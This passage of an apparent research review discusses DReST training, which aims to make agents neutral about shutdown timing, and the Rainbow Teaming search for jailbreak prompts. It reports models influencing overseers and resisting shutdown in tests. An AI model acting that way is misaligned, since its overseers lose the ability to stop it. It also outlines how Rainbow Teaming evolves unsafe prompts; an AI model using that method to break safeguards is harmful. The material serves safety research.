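| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
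| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The paper reports that DReST agents' usefulness in unfamiliar grids was 11% higher than ordinary agents' with PPO and 18% higher with A2C, although the table's figures give 17% for A2C. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduce overfitting. DReST also divides each coin's value by $m$, unlike the ordinary reward, which could contribute to the difference. So could the many short attempts DReST agents make, which may be easier to complete in an unfamiliar grid.

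### Results in language models

To train a language model, Cullen and colleagues turned the grid into a multiple-choice question. The prompt describes two coins and the button, and offers five actions. After training on 400 such questions, Llama-3.2-3B was tested on 1,000 new questions and always took the best coin for the length it chose. It chose the long option 436 times and the short one 564 times, while a model trained with the ordinary reward always chose the long one.

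The models then had a chance to gain reward by influencing a human overseer. The ordinary model did so in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. But there were only two options, so a model that had merely learned to answer at random would score about 50%.

The team's later experiment makes that explanation unlikely. The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 prompts in which each option led to a known length. It then tested them on 500 prompts with gambles like the one above, where influencing shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length.

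| Measure, before → after DReST | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.42 → 0.23 |
| Prompts where influencing shutdown is the likeliest choice | 59% → 1% | 53% → 0% |

Both models ended well below 0.5, and Llama started below it, so a general shift towards random answers can't explain the change. The evidence that they learned Neutrality+ is weaker. A neutral agent should influence shutdown when doing so improves the score for every length. In that case, Qwen favoured influencing shutdown but Llama remained reluctant, so Llama may have learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown.

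The remaining probabilities are also high for a safety measure. At 0.23 per opportunity, an agent would influence shutdown at least once in ten independent opportunities 93% of the time. Always taking the model's most likely answer would nearly eliminate such influence, but it would also make the choice of length fixed instead of random. The later experiment compares each model only with its untrained version, so some of the change could come from fine-tuning in general. In all these tests, the model picks a labelled answer, which is much simpler than working in a sandbox that someone is about to close.

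### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out a large loss. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a DReST agent averages 3, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the DReST agent would still press the button only half the time and average 501. The loss has no upper limit because the second coin can be worth any amount. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that it is better to have kept the money whether or not jail follows, overlooking that paying makes jail less likely.

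Thorstad also questions whether the tradeoff is necessary, because the usual arguments that shutdown will be difficult rely on assumptions that need more support. One assumption is that an agent will care so little about human preferences that it causes a catastrophe after people have urgently asked it to stop. In a test of 13 models, the three most capable resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time, but the test involved mathematics problems, not catastrophes. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by clarifying the instructions.

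Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They chose it because counting all coins would reward the preference for long episodes that they want to remove. Thornley comes closest to answering the objection about usefulness, arguing that an agent can still be useful under Neutrality+. Such an agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect their chance of dying at any moment, but still makes plans and works.

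This answers part of the objection, since the agent makes good use of whatever time it gets. But in the gamble above it still gives up 3 points, even if its user would have wanted it to keep running. The total loss depends on how often useful work requires an agent to extend its own running time, which Cullen and colleagues haven't measured.

### Rainbow Teaming: from game levels to prompts

Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), takes an idea about choosing training situations and applies it to language models. It starts with methods for game agents, including MAESTRO, which trains a student on high-regret pairs of level and opponent. Samvelyan then searches for weaknesses in an already trained football-playing agent. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's position and stores the highest-regret situations found for each.

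*Rainbow Teaming* applies the same kind of search to prompts that make a language model give unsafe replies. As *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) explains, most evolutionary searches look for a single best solution, whereas this one collects many different strong ones. Its grid has ten categories of risk, such as fraud, and ten styles of attack, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and each round has three steps:

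1. The software picks a prompt from the grid and a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the cell's risk and style. The software discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The target model answers the new prompt. A judge compares the answer with the one that the cell's current prompt produced, and the prompt with the less safe answer takes the cell.

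After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid produced unsafe replies. Without the similarity check, 99% did, but the prompts were much more alike. *RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that storing only one prompt per cell still limits variety.

Samvelyan built 15 such grids and trained the model to imitate safe refusals on the prompts from 12 of them. On prompts from the other three, attack success fell from 92% to 0.3%, while scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than one point. But a new search against the fine-tuned model reached 39% attack success, so here too an adaptive attack succeeded far more often than a fixed one. These results concern harmful requests, not prompt injection.

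### The principle that transferred and the guarantee that didn't

The principle that transferred from games is to look for situations where the learner's regret is high. Regret is easier to detect with harmful prompts than in a maze. Samvelyan points out that a safe reply always exists, so every unsafe reply falls short of what the model could have done, and no prompt is like a maze that can't be solved. This wouldn't be true for an agent that also has a task to complete, because an attacker could make the task impossible.

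MAESTRO's guarantee doesn't carry over to Rainbow Teaming. In a two-player zero-sum game, if MAESTRO's training reaches equilibrium, the student's policy is a best response to a regret-maximising mix of levels and opponents. Rainbow Teaming has no such equilibrium, because the target model learns only after the search, by imitation. The search also covers only the risks and styles that its designers listed. Samvelyan expects that repeating the search and fine-tuning several times would make the model more robust, but doesn't test this in the thesis.

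### How the two kinds of learner differ

The first DReST agents initially moved in each of the four directions with equal probability, and the training algorithm at first forced a random move half the time. A language model already strongly favors some answers when training starts, and it explores only by sampling its own answers. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave the long options an average probability of 0.995. If that were its probability on every prompt, a series of 32 attempts would include a short option only 15% of the time.

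DReST partly compensates for this. With $\lambda$ at 0.9, a model that first chooses the short option on the 17th attempt earns $0.9^{-8}=2.3$ times the normal reward. But the larger reward can't help if the model never tries that option. In the text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds, encouraging models to explore didn't stop them from settling on a shortcut.

Prior knowledge also has advantages. A language model can understand a new kind of task from its description, while the small networks needed rotated and reflected copies of their training grids to do well on new grids. Rainbow Teaming also relies on this knowledge. It uses a language model to rewrite prompts, such as turning a request about fraud into one about hacking, because random changes to a sentence would rarely produce a meaningful prompt.

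The range of possible actions may be the biggest obstacle to using DReST on real agents. A coding agent can write any command, and its episodes can end after almost any number of steps. The trainer would have to decide which lengths count as the same and estimate $m$ for each. Thornley and colleagues show that a rough estimate may be enough. When they left out the division by $m$, neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. But an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 can still choose the same length 89% of the time. A coding agent might also leave itself notes in files, which would let it alternate between lengths instead of choosing at random.

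### Separating transfer from retuning

Cullen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.9 for the gridworld networks but lowered it to 0.8 for Llama-3.2-3B to make training faster and more effective. An agent that chooses the same length 32 times in a row earns 20% of the full reward on the last attempt with $\lambda$ at 0.9, but only 3% at 0.8. Their main results don't include a language model trained at 0.9, so they don't show whether the gridworld setting would have worked for one.

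A direct test would choose every DReST setting in gridworlds before any language model is trained. Three copies of the same model would then train on the same tasks for the same number of updates. One would use an ordinary reward, one DReST with the gridworld settings, and one DReST with settings tuned on the language model. The ordinary reward would need as much tuning, or the comparison would favour DReST. Researchers would test each copy in a sandbox where it can spend effort to delay its shutdown, and count both the delays and the completed tasks.

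If the gridworld settings worked about as well as the tuned ones, and both beat the ordinary reward, the method would have transferred unchanged. If only the tuned settings beat the ordinary reward, the idea would have transferred, but the gridworld experiments would have been a poor guide to using it.

For Rainbow Teaming, the equivalent test would be to fine-tune one model on prompts from the full grid and another on the same number of prompts from a search that ignores variety, then have a different attacker try to break both. Rainbow Teaming compares versions of the search by how many successful attacks they find, not by how robust a model becomes after training on them.
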